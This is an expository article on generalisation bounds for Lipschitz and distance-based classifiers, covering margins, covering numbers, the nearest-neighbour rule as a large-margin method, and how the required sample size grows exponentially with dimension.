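# Distance-based classifiers and the curse of dimensionality in generalisation bounds for Lipschitz functions

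## What a generalisation bound for a Lipschitz classifier says

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "7" to a scanned digit. Most classifiers compute a number, called the score, and use it to choose the label. With two labels, written +1 and −1, the label is usually the sign of the score. A Lipschitz classifier is one whose score cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the input changes. Examples include the support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example.

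A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) derived such bounds for Lipschitz classifiers on inputs with any notion of distance. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) asked whether the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input, could explain why neural networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. They concluded that it could not explain this alone, because the number of examples the guarantee needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

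### Distances, scores and margins

A metric space is a set of objects with a distance ρ(x, x′) between any two of them. The distance must be symmetric, be zero only between an object and itself, and satisfy the triangle inequality ρ(x, z) ≤ ρ(x, y) + ρ(y, z), which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Points in d-dimensional space with straight-line distance are one example. Strings with the edit distance are another. The strings "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1 because one insertion turns the first into the second. For strings, graphs or images, it is often easier to define a sensible distance than to supply the inner products that a support vector machine needs. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) note in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* that any attempt to represent edit distance by inner products distorts the distances by a large factor.

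The diameter D of the space is the largest distance between two of its points. A cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions has diameter √d. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel between 0 and 1, are points in such a cube with d = 784, so D = 28.

The Lipschitz constant L of a score function f is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ρ(x, x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. On the number line, f(x) = 3x has L = 3. In any metric space the distance to a fixed point has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, by the triangle inequality. The label itself has no finite Lipschitz constant on the line, since it jumps from −1 to +1 at the threshold. This is why the theory works with scores.

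The margin γ of an example is how far its score f(x) lies on the correct side of the threshold. For labels y = ±1, the margin is y·f(x), so a score of 0.8 gives a margin of 0.8 if the true label is +1 and −0.8, an error, if it is −1. With more than two labels, Neyshabur and colleagues subtract the highest score among the other labels from the score of the correct label. The margin of a classifier on a whole training set can mean the smallest margin of any example, but a single unusual example can then determine it. In their experiments, they let 5% of the examples have margins below γ.

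If f has Lipschitz constant L, an example x with margin γ lies at least γ/L from the decision boundary. At any point s on the boundary, f(s) = 0, so the score changes by γ between x and s, and therefore γ ≤ L · ρ(x, s). With L = 2 and γ = 0.5, x is at least 0.25 from the boundary. Von Luxburg and Bousquet rescale f so that the smallest absolute score on the training data is 1. This minimum distance then becomes 1/L, which they treat as the margin.

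### Training error, test error and the gap

In the standard setting, the m training examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution over inputs and labels, and new examples come from the same distribution. A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. For example, a classifier that gets 20 of 1,000 training examples wrong and has a test error of 9% has a gap of 7 percentage points.

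A bound on this gap can hold for every distribution, even though some kinds of input may rarely appear in the sample. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain why with a table of coffee ratings. Tasters who never buy cheap coffee learn nothing about it, but they will rarely encounter it later either, so not knowing about it causes them few errors. If the tasters change their shopping habits, the new data come from a different distribution and the theorem no longer applies.

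The capacity of a class of functions is the number of examples needed to guarantee that the gap is small for every function in the class. Neyshabur and colleagues give a rough equivalent, the largest number of examples on which the class can reach a low training error even when the labels are random. For example, the classifiers that answer +1 inside one interval of the number line and −1 outside it have a small capacity. They can produce every labelling of two points but not of three, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one.

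### One function, or one chosen from many

For a single function that somebody fixes before looking at the data, the gap is an easy matter. Each training example counts as 0 (correct) or 1 (wrong), the average of these m numbers is the training error, and the expected value of the average is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

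P(|training error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 0.013.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function fixed before seeing the data, so it does not cover one that a learner picks afterwards for its low training error. Suppose 1,024 classifiers all guess at random, and ten examples are labelled by coin flips. Each classifier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. A learner who selects that classifier reports a training error of zero, but its test error is 50%.

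The remedy is to demand more: with high probability the gap must be small for all functions in the class at the same time. Whichever function the learner then selects, by whatever procedure, the guarantee covers it. For a finite class of N functions the proof takes one more step, the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the N functions has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2N·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the result that Petersen and Zech state for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

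|training error − test error| ≤ √( (log N + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Only the logarithm of N enters, because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially in m and so absorbs a large number of functions cheaply. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives these values:

| Functions in the class (N) | log N | Guaranteed gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
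| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 4.0 |
| 2^10,000 | 6,931 | 59 |
| 2^30,000 | 20,794 | 102 |

Going from a million functions to a million million adds one percentage point to the bound. The bound starts to become too loose to be useful when log N is comparable to m. The bound in the last row is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

Solving for m instead gives the number of examples needed, m ≥ (log N + log(2/δ)) / (2ε²). For a million functions, a gap of at most 5 percentage points takes about 3,500 examples. A neural network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, and the same formula then gives about 4.4 billion examples. Neyshabur and colleagues reject parameter counting because networks in practical use often have more parameters than examples. Petersen and Zech caution that such results are upper bounds, so a vacuous one does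 not prove that learning fails. Still, a guarantee for such networks has to use some other property of the function, and the Lipschitz constant is a natural candidate.

### Treating an infinite class as a finite one

The class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L is infinite, so log N is infinite and the formula above gives no useful bound. But many of these functions are nearly the same. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius r that together contain it. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between their scores at any input. The centres of the balls then form a finite list, and every function in the class is within r of a function on that list.

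An example is the class of functions f(x) = wx, where x is between 0 and 1 and w is between −1 and 1. Two of these functions differ by at most the difference in their values of w, so 100 centres, at w = −0.99, −0.97 and so on up to 0.99, cover the class at radius 0.01.

One obstacle remains. Two functions that differ by 0.01 everywhere may still disagree on many labels, if many scores lie close to zero. The proof therefore replaces the count of errors with a loss that slopes, and this is where the margin comes in. The ramp loss is 1 when y·f(x) ≤ 0, is 0 when y·f(x) ≥ γ, and falls in a straight line between. Von Luxburg and Bousquet use it with γ = 1, though their printed formula puts the upper threshold at −1 instead of 0 and leaves the loss undefined between the two; Gottlieb and colleagues give the correct form. A change of r in the score moves the ramp loss by at most r/γ. Replacing a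 function by its nearest centre thus shifts the average loss on the training data by at most r/γ, and the expected loss on new data by no more than that. If N(r) is the covering number at radius r, the finite-class bound applied to the centres yields, for every function in the class,

gap in ramp loss ≤ √( (log N(r) + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ) + 2r/γ.

Petersen and Zech prove a general version of this for any Lipschitz loss. The average ramp loss is at least the error rate and at most the share of examples with margin below γ. So the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus the right-hand side.

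In the example with f(x) = wx, take γ = 0.5, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. At radius 0.01 the bound is about 6 percentage points, of which 4 come from the term 2r/γ. At radius 0.001 there are 1,000 centres instead of 100, but the logarithm increases only slightly, and the bound falls to 2.7 points. A finer cover adds little to the logarithm because this class has a single adjustable number, w. The class of all Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional space is far larger, and the logarithm of its covering number grows exponentially with d.

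A union bound is also wasteful. It adds up the failure probabilities of the centres as if they never failed together, when in fact neighbouring centres err on much the same examples. Rademacher complexity avoids this by measuring the class as a whole. Attach to each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in the class F can match the signs:

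R(F) = E [ max over f in F of | (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ].

E averages over the signs and the draw of the sample, and for an infinite class the maximum becomes a least upper bound. A class containing only the constant function 1 has complexity of about 0.08 at m = 100, which is the typical size of an average of 100 random signs. A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity 1, because some function in the class always matches the signs exactly.

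The corresponding theorem is that, if all functions in F stay between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of every one of them on the sample lies within

2R(F) + b·√( 2 log(1/δ) / m )

of its expected value. To bound a classifier's gap, one takes F to be the losses of the classifiers. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They did the same for Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the Rademacher complexity by combining covering numbers at many radii instead of one.

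### Why only L·D/γ can matter

Multiplying a score function by 10 keeps the sign of every score, and therefore every prediction, the same. But it also multiplies L and the margin of every correctly classified example by 10. If a guarantee depended on L alone, scaling the scores down would improve it without changing the classifier. If it depended on γ alone, scaling them up would do the same. The ratio L/γ doesn't change because rescaling multiplies L and γ by the same factor. This ratio is the Lipschitz constant of f(x)/γ, and the ramp loss depends on the score only through f(x)/γ.

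The effect is large in neural networks. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that dividing all weights by the same number leaves the error count unchanged, so the weights can be made arbitrarily small. In a network of k = 10 layers without additive constants, and with the common activation function that replaces negative values by zero, halving every weight divides the scores by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Training tends to increase the weights, because the usual training loss keeps falling as the scores of correct labels grow, even after the training error reaches zero. Comparing two such networks by the size of their weights, without their margins, therefore mostly measures how long each was trained.

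The ratio L/γ still depends on the unit of the input. If the score is a pure number and the inputs are positions in metres, L is a rate per metre, and switching to millimetres divides it by 1,000 without changing the classifier. The switch also multiplies the diameter D by 1,000, so L·D does not change, and L·D/γ depends on neither the unit of the score nor the unit of the input. The number of examples m, the dimension d and the failure probability δ are pure numbers. A bound built from these six quantities can therefore use L, D and γ only through L·D/γ.

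L·D is the most that the score can vary across the space, and L·D/γ is that range measured in margins. If both labels occur with margin γ, the score must range at least from −γ to γ, so L·D/γ is at least 2. Larger values allow more complicated boundaries. Gottlieb and colleagues bound the complexity of Lipschitz classifiers by L·D/γ raised to a power that measures the dimension of the space. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) sets the margin to 1 and uses L·D as a quantity for a learning algorithm to minimise.

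Checking the units can also reveal errors in published formulas. Neyshabur and colleagues quote von Luxburg and Bousquet's capacity result as proportional to (L/γ)^d · D, with the diameter outside the power. Switching from metres to millimetres would shrink this expression by a factor of 1,000^(d−1), so the required number of examples would depend on the choice of unit. The diameter belongs inside the power. The correction doesn't change Neyshabur and colleagues' conclusion, because the expression grows exponentially with d either way.

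A learner usually knows L/γ only after training, but the theorem's class must be fixed beforehand. To handle this, we can list 100 possible values of the ratio in advance, apply the bound to each with failure probability δ/100, and use the smallest listed value that is at least the observed one. In the finite-class formula, this adds only log 100, about 4.6, to the numerator.

Suppose a classifier has a known Lipschitz constant L and was trained on m examples from a d-dimensional space of diameter D, and nearly all of those examples have margin at least γ. What error rate on new data can we guarantee, and if that guarantee is vacuous, how many more examples would make it useful?

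## Building a classifier from distances

To build a classifier, Von Luxburg and Bousquet first choose a distance ρ between inputs. Then, among all score functions f with yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every training example, they pick one with the smallest Lipschitz constant L. Although there are infinitely many functions to choose from, a short formula gives a solution, which assigns the same labels as the nearest-neighbour rule.

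### Choosing the distance

Besides the edit distance, von Luxburg and Bousquet name the earth mover's distance, which suits images. Gottlieb and colleagues use a simple version for two sets with the same number of points. It is the smallest average distance between paired points, over all ways of pairing the points of one set one-to-one with those of the other. For the sets {0, 5} and {1, 6} on the number line, the best pairing is 0 with 1 and 5 with 6, so the distance is 1.

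The method assumes that inputs close together are likely to have the same label, as Hein, Bousquet and Schölkopf (2004) state in *Maximal margin classification for metric spaces*. Whether this holds depends on the distance. Gottlieb and colleagues tested this on outlines of five-petalled and six-petalled flowers, each shifted by a random amount. The nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 0.39 with the straight-line distance between pixel vectors and 0.13 with an earth mover's distance. Two support vector machines had errors of 0.39 and 0.43. The earth mover's version cuts each image into 256 small blocks and matches blocks wherever they lie, so it depends less on the flower's position. The data set was small, and Gottlieb and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of the methods than on the error rates.

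Hein and colleagues also warn that a distance may be meaningful only when it is small. An edit distance of 1 or 2 means that two sequences are nearly the same, but the distance between unrelated sequences is large and fairly arbitrary, and it can still influence the classifier. They suggest replacing ρ with a function such as ρ/(1 + ρ), which is also a valid distance. This function maps 1 to 0.5, 50 to 0.98 and 100 to 0.99, so large distances become almost equal.

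### Why a small Lipschitz constant gives a large margin

The 1 in the constraint yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 fixes the scale of the scores, so we cannot reduce L just by scaling f down. As the previous section showed, every training input then lies at least 1/L from the decision boundary, so minimising L maximises this guaranteed distance.

In the input space, 1/L is only a lower bound on the margin. For example, if the space consists of two points at distance 2, one of each label, no input lies on the boundary. To get a margin of exactly 1/L, von Luxburg and Bousquet embed the inputs in a larger space, the Arens–Eells space, where Lipschitz functions become linear. It is a Banach space, which is a vector space where every vector has a length and every Cauchy sequence converges.

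We can think of a vector in this space as a shipping order that lists where a carrier collects goods and where it delivers them, in equal total amounts. The length of the vector is the cost of the cheapest way to carry out the order, when moving one unit from x to x′ costs ρ(x, x′). The construction adds a depot at distance D from every input, where D is the diameter of the input space, and maps the input x to the order "collect one unit at x and deliver it to the depot". Subtracting the vector for x′ from the vector for x gives an order to move one unit from x to x′, which costs ρ(x, x′), so the distances between inputs stay the same.

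In this analogy, f(x) is the price of one unit at x, and the price at the depot is 0. The value of an order is the total price of everything collected minus the total price of everything delivered, which is linear in the order. If prices differ by at most L per unit of distance, no order is worth more than L times its shipping cost. This bound on price differences also holds between the depot and any other point, because |f| never exceeds L·D when f takes both signs. The boundary f = 0 is now a hyperplane, and the distance to it from the vector of a training input xᵢ is exactly |f(xᵢ)|/L. When the smallest |f(xᵢ)| over the training inputs is 1, the smallest of these distances is 1/L.

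The size of the margin depends on which larger space we use. Hein and colleagues represent x by the function ρ(x, ·) − ρ(x₀, ·), where x₀ is some fixed input, and measure a function's length by its largest absolute value. This also preserves every distance between inputs. But von Luxburg and Bousquet define two functions on a four-point space whose sizes are 0.17 and 0.25 in their own construction and 0.37 and 0.28 in Hein and colleagues' construction. An algorithm that prefers the smaller function would choose the first function in their construction and the second in Hein and colleagues'.

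### Extending scores from the training inputs to the whole space

Suppose we have chosen scores a₁, …, aₘ for the m training inputs and nothing else. The smallest Lipschitz constant compatible with them is

L₀ = max over i, j of (aᵢ − aⱼ) / ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The extension lemma states that some function on the whole space takes these scores at the training inputs and has Lipschitz constant L₀, so filling in the rest of the space costs nothing. Gottlieb and colleagues trace the result to Whitney and to McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*. The function is

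u(x) = min over i of ( aᵢ + L₀·ρ(x, xᵢ) ).

At each training input xⱼ, the function u takes the required value aⱼ. The term with i = j equals aⱼ, and every other term, aᵢ + L₀·ρ(xⱼ, xᵢ), is at least aⱼ by the definition of L₀, so the minimum is aⱼ. The function u is also Lipschitz with constant L₀. When x moves to x′, each distance ρ(x, xᵢ) changes by at most ρ(x, x′), by the triangle inequality. Each term therefore changes by at most L₀·ρ(x, x′), and so does their minimum, u.

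The same argument works for

ℓ(x) = max over i of ( aᵢ − L₀·ρ(x, xᵢ) ),

and for any weighted average of u and ℓ. Any other extension with Lipschitz constant L₀ lies between the two, since it can rise or fall by at most L₀·ρ(x, xᵢ) between xᵢ and x. *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) proves the lemma for infinite sets of starting points too, with a greatest lower bound in place of the minimum.

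### The nearest-neighbour rule as a solution

Write X+ and X− for the sets of positive and negative training inputs, ρ(x, X+) for the distance from x to the nearest positive one, and ρ(X+, X−) for the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. Any f that meets the constraints is at least 1 on one side of the closest such pair and at most −1 on the other. It changes by at least 2 over the distance ρ(X+, X−), so

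L ≥ 2 / ρ(X+, X−).

Extending the labels themselves, with aᵢ = yᵢ, attains this value, so it is the optimum. The margin 1/L is half the distance between the two classes. Von Luxburg and Bousquet also give a second solution,

g(x) = ( ρ(x, X−) − ρ(x, X+) ) / ρ(X+, X−).

At a positive training input, ρ(x, X+) = 0 and ρ(x, X−) is at least ρ(X+, X−), so g(x) ≥ 1. By the same argument, g(x) ≤ −1 at a negative training input. The distance to a set has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the difference of two such distances has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dividing by ρ(X+, X−) gives the optimal L, 2/ρ(X+, X−).

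The score g(x) is positive exactly when the nearest positive example is closer than the nearest negative one, so its sign is the label of the nearest training example. By this result, copying the nearest label is a large-margin method, like the support vector machine, although it is usually presented as a rule of thumb. Replacing ρ by ρ/(1 + ρ) changes none of these predictions, because it preserves the order of the distances. The replacement can matter only when we allow training errors or restrict the functions.

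Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026) use the same difference of distances in *Margin in Abstract Spaces* to restate the condition for separability. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can separate a sample with margin γ if and only if the two classes are at least 2γ apart. For more than two labels, *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) scores each label by the negative of the distance to the nearest training example with that label. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the approach carries over to the multiclass case.

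For example, suppose the inputs are points on the number line, with positive examples at 0 and 1 and negative examples at 3 and 4. The closest pair with different labels is 1 and 3, so ρ(X+, X−) = 2 and L = 1. The table shows each solution's scores.

| Input x | Lowest extension ℓ(x) | Highest extension u(x) | Midpoint of the two | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
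| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Between 1 and 3 all solutions are equal, because the score has to fall by 2 over a distance of 2 and can't fall any faster. The boundary is at 2, at distance 1/L = 1 from the nearest example on each side. At x = 6 the solutions differ even in sign, so two functions that fit the data with the smallest possible L can still give different labels far from the data. The midpoint of the highest and lowest extensions always has the same sign as the nearest-neighbour rule, as von Luxburg and Bousquet prove, but the extensions themselves need not.

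### Allowing some training errors

One wrong label can spoil this solution. Suppose we add an example at 0.5 that is wrongly labelled −1. The smallest distance between the classes falls from 2 to 0.5, L rises from 1 to 4, and the classifier now gives the label −1 to every input between 0.25 and 0.75.

The soft-margin version lets examples miss the constraint at a price. Each example gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the constraint becomes yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and the quantity to minimise is L + C·Σξᵢ, where the user chooses C. We can again avoid searching over functions. Given any candidate f, keep its scores at the training inputs and replace it everywhere else by the midpoint extension. The slacks stay the same and L does not increase. So there is always a solution of this form, which von Luxburg and Bousquet call a representer theorem, and the only unknowns are the m training scores aᵢ, the m slacks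 and L. Finding them is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints:

minimise L + C·Σξᵢ subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0, yᵢ·aᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and aᵢ − aⱼ ≤ L·ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all i and j.

In the example with the extra negative point and C = 1, the optimum is L = 1. The point at 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 and a slack of 1.5, so the objective is 2.5, compared with 4 for fitting every label. The boundary stays at 2, and the classifier labels the extra point positive. For C above 2, fitting every label gives the lower objective again.

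Standard software solves linear programs, but this one has a constraint for every ordered pair of examples, so 10,000 examples produce about 100 million constraints.

### Support vector machines and sums of distances

So far f could be any Lipschitz function. If we allow only some of them, the same minimisation gives other known algorithms.

Suppose the inputs are vectors and f must be linear, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. The Lipschitz constant of f is then the length of w, and minimising this length subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 is the support vector machine. Users often specify the method through a kernel, a function that gives the inner products between inputs. Hein and colleagues show that the solution depends only on the distances the kernel induces, so two kernels with the same distances give the same classifier.

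Another choice is a weighted sum of distances to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ρ(xᵢ, x) + b, where the aᵢ are now weights. The Lipschitz constant of f is at most Σ|aᵢ|. Minimising this upper bound instead of L itself gives the linear programming machine, which Graepel and co-authors proposed in 1999. Hein and colleagues derive the same algorithm from their own construction and note that the sum can also include distances to unlabelled inputs.

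For the four examples on the line, the three methods agree on the boundary. The support vector machine gives f(x) = 2 − x. The linear programming machine can use f(x) = ½·|x − 4| − ½·|x|, which equals 2 − x between 0 and 4 and is constant outside that interval. Both functions have L = 1. In higher dimensions the methods can differ a lot, since a linear boundary cannot bend around individual examples as the nearest-neighbour boundary does. Von Luxburg and Bousquet find that the complexity of the sums of distances falls faster as m grows than that of all Lipschitz functions.

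Ashlagi and colleagues ask when such sums are learnable in every metric space. They consider sums without the constant b and with Σ|aᵢ| ≤ 1. A finite number of examples is always enough if the margin is more than a third of the diameter, but in some spaces no number is enough if the margin is below a third. If Σ|aᵢ| replaces L, the guarantee requires L·D/γ < 3. This ratio is at least 2 for any data with both labels, so the guarantee covers only very simple problems. A guarantee for smaller margins needs an assumption about the space. It is enough that, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space.

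### What can go wrong

Sums of distances cannot separate every training set. Take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, and measure distance by walking along the sides. Neighbouring corners are at distance 1 and opposite corners at distance 2. Give one pair of opposite corners, x₁ and x₂, the label +1 and the other pair, x₃ and x₄, the label −1. For every corner x,

ρ(x₁, x) + ρ(x₂, x) = ρ(x₃, x) + ρ(x₄, x) = 2.

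(A misprint in von Luxburg and Bousquet's text turns the second sum into an equation.) It follows that any function f that is a weighted sum of the four distances plus a constant satisfies f(x₁) + f(x₂) = f(x₃) + f(x₄). To fit the labels, the left side must be at least 2 and the right side at most −2, so no such f fits them. The function g still works because it uses distances to sets of points. With L = 2, it equals 1 at each positive corner and −1 at each negative corner. A support vector machine also cannot use these distances without distorting them, because they fail Schoenberg's condition for distances between points in a space with inner products.

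Von Luxburg and Bousquet add a second example, using the same four points with only x₄ positive, meant to show that distances to the training inputs can fail where distances to other inputs would help. The example is mistaken as printed, because f(x) = 1 − 2·ρ(x₄, x) meets all four constraints.

In their third example, a sum of distances on five points has a Lipschitz constant of 2 if we check only the four training inputs, but the fifth point raises it to 4. A Lipschitz constant measured on the training data is only a lower bound on the true one. The extension formulas avoid this problem because their L is proven to hold everywhere. For other classes of functions, we need a way to compute L, or at least an upper bound such as Σ|aᵢ|, before we can minimise it. Von Luxburg and Bousquet say that in many cases there is no obvious formula, and that it is then unclear how to do the minimisation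 efficiently.

They also warn that optimising over all Lipschitz functions may overfit, and recommend a smaller class, but don't say which one to choose. Overfitting is clearest when the labels are noisy numbers instead of classes. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, point out that if a function fits noisy values exactly, its error at each training input equals the noise in that value. With Gaussian noise, the largest of these errors grows without limit as the number of examples increases.

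Their remedy keeps the midpoint formula but applies it to averaged labels instead of raw ones. They split the sample in two and, for each input in the first part, average the labels of nearby inputs from the second part. For a target accuracy of 0.1 with L = 1, they average 100 labels within a distance of 0.05. They prove that, given enough data, the result is close to the true function everywhere at once. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

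### Making the method fast

The nearest-neighbour solution needs no training beyond storing the data, but classifying a new input can require computing its distance to all m examples. The soft-margin program instead needs heavy computation during training. It also penalises scores by how far they miss their targets, although we usually care about the number of errors. Gottlieb and colleagues address both problems for data of low doubling dimension, meaning that a small number of balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space.

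To classify quickly, they use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which returns an example at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one. On such data, the search time grows with log m instead of m. They start from the highest extension u, cut off at −1 and 1, and show that an approximate search changes its score by at most 2ε. This makes the error bound worse, as if L were larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 32ε), which is 2 for ε = 1/64.

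Their classifier uses u instead of the midpoint, so it differs slightly from the nearest-neighbour rule. It labels inputs within ρ(X+, X−)/2 of a negative example −1, up to the approximation, and everything else +1. In the example on the line, it labels the input 6 as positive, although the nearest example, at 4, is negative. The error bound is the same for both rules because it depends on L and not on which extension we pick.

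The other task is to decide which training examples to give up. For a fixed L, two examples with different labels that are closer than 2/L cannot both keep their labels with the required margin. If an edge joins every such pair, the task is to remove as few examples as possible so that no edges remain, which is the minimum vertex cover problem. This problem is hard for general graphs, but here every edge joins a positive and a negative example, and fast exact algorithms exist for such graphs. On the real line with the odd negative example at 0.5 and L = 1, the only edges join 0.5 to 0 and to 1, so removing 0.5 solves the problem with one error.

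The remaining step is to choose L. A larger L allows fewer training errors but increases the complexity term in the error bound. The number of errors changes only when 2/L passes the distance between some pair with different labels, so there are at most about m² values to try, which takes time proportional to m^4.373 in total. Gottlieb and colleagues reduce this time in stages by testing fewer values of L, finding the cover only approximately and merging nearby points. The fastest version takes time nearly proportional to m and gives an error bound within a factor of slightly more than 2 of the best one. Its running time also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the doubling dimension, so it is fast only when that dimension is small.

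## Counting Lipschitz functions and how the count grows with dimension

The finite-class bound from the first section depends on the logarithm of the covering number N(r), the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within r of at least one of them. To estimate N(r) for Lipschitz functions, we first cover the inputs with small balls, then use the scores at the centres of these balls to cover the functions. This works because a Lipschitz score cannot change much inside a small ball.

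### Covering the inputs

Let B(t) be the smallest number of balls of radius t that cover the inputs. Suppose the inputs are the points of the cube [0,1]^d, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. A ball of radius t is then a cube with sides of length 2t. Five intervals of length 0.2 cover each axis, so 5^d balls of radius 0.1 cover the cube. Fewer would not be enough, because each ball has volume 0.2^d and the cube has volume 1. In general, B(t) = ⌈1/(2t)⌉^d, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

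With t = 0.1, this gives 25 balls for d = 2 and about 9.8 million for d = 10. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, it gives about 10^548.

The packing number is the largest number of points that fit in the space while staying a given distance apart. For example, points at least 0.2 apart can sit at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on each axis, so 6^d of them fit in the cube. Covering and packing numbers bound each other. Points more than 2t apart must lie in different balls of radius t, so the covering number B(t) is at least the number of such points. If we instead keep adding points more than t apart until no more fit, every input lies within t of a chosen point. The balls of radius t around the chosen points then cover the space, so B(t) is at most the number of chosen points.

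Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives the same kind of growth. Covering a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions takes at most (3/t)^d balls of radius t, and comparing volumes shows that it takes at least (1/t)^d. The upper bound is standard, and *Regression via Kirszbraun Extension* (Biess, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) uses it in its error bound.

### From balls to functions

The class consists of all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most L and |f| ≤ L·D. Any score in this setting that takes both positive and negative values satisfies the bound on |f|. Without that bound, the class would contain every constant function, and no finite list of functions could approximate them all.

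Cover the inputs with balls of radius r/(4L), and round the score of f at each centre to the nearest multiple of r/2. Now put two functions in the same group if their rounded scores agree at every centre. Their true scores at a centre then differ by at most r/2. Moving from the centre to any other input in the ball changes each score by at most r/4, so the two functions differ by at most r/4 + r/2 + r/4 = r everywhere. One function from each group therefore makes a complete list. Each centre has at most 2⌈2LD/r⌉ + 1 possible rounded scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so

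N(r) ≤ (2⌈2LD/r⌉ + 1)^B(r/(4L)).

For L = 1, this is the upper bound in a theorem that von Luxburg and Bousquet quote from Kolmogorov and Tihomirov (1961). *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) gives a variant for scores between 0 and 1, with 8/r in place of the number of rounded scores and balls of half the radius. Its proof uses the extension lemma to build the listed functions from grid values at the centres. Picking an existing function from each group is simpler because it avoids having to check that the rounded scores themselves belong to a Lipschitz function.

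This count is too generous, because it lets the rounded scores at neighbouring centres differ by any amount. In the cube under the maximum distance, neighbouring centres are at most r/(2L) apart, so the score changes by at most r/2 between them. The rounded score then stays the same or moves one step up or down. A path can wind through all the small cubes and visit each one once. After the first centre, each new one offers only three choices, so

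N(r) ≤ (2⌈2LD/r⌉ + 1) · 3^(B(r/(4L)) − 1).

The number of possible scores now appears only once in the bound, and log N(r) is at most a constant times the number of balls, plus a small term. Other connected sets may have no path that visits every cell exactly once. For these sets, *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) uses a walk that may return to earlier cells but has length at most a constant times the number of cells.

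Kolmogorov and Tihomirov's version has 2 instead of 3 and balls of twice the radius. It requires the space to be connected and centred, meaning that every set of diameter 2t fits in a ball of radius t. Von Luxburg and Bousquet apply it to the cube with Euclidean distance, which is not centred. For example, the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 0.2 have diameter 0.2, but the smallest ball containing them has radius 0.115, which is more than 0.1. The cube is centred under the maximum distance. The error doesn't affect the rate they derive for a fixed d, because the argument with neighbouring cells also works for Euclidean distance with a different constant.

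### A matching lower bound

The upper bound could be large merely because the proof overcounts. To rule this out, we look for many Lipschitz functions that are far from one another.

Suppose n inputs are pairwise more than 2r/L apart, and let a be L/2 times the smallest distance between two of them, so a > r. There are 2^n ways to give each input a score of +a or −a. In each case, any two scores differ by at most 2a, which is at most L times the distance between their inputs, so the extension lemma gives a function with these scores and Lipschitz constant at most L. Any two of these 2^n functions differ by 2a > 2r at one of the inputs, so no entry of the list is within r of both. Therefore N(r) ≥ 2^n.

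n can be at least B(2r/L) because of the link between packing and covering. For L = 1, von Luxburg and Bousquet state this exponent only for connected and centred spaces, and the smaller B(4r/L) for other spaces. The argument above does not need the space to be connected or centred, as long as r is less than L·D.

For a cube with sides of length D under the maximum distance, the two bounds become

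⌈LD/(2r)⌉^d · log 2 ≤ log N(r) ≤ ⌈2LD/r⌉^d · log 3 + log(2⌈2LD/r⌉ + 1).

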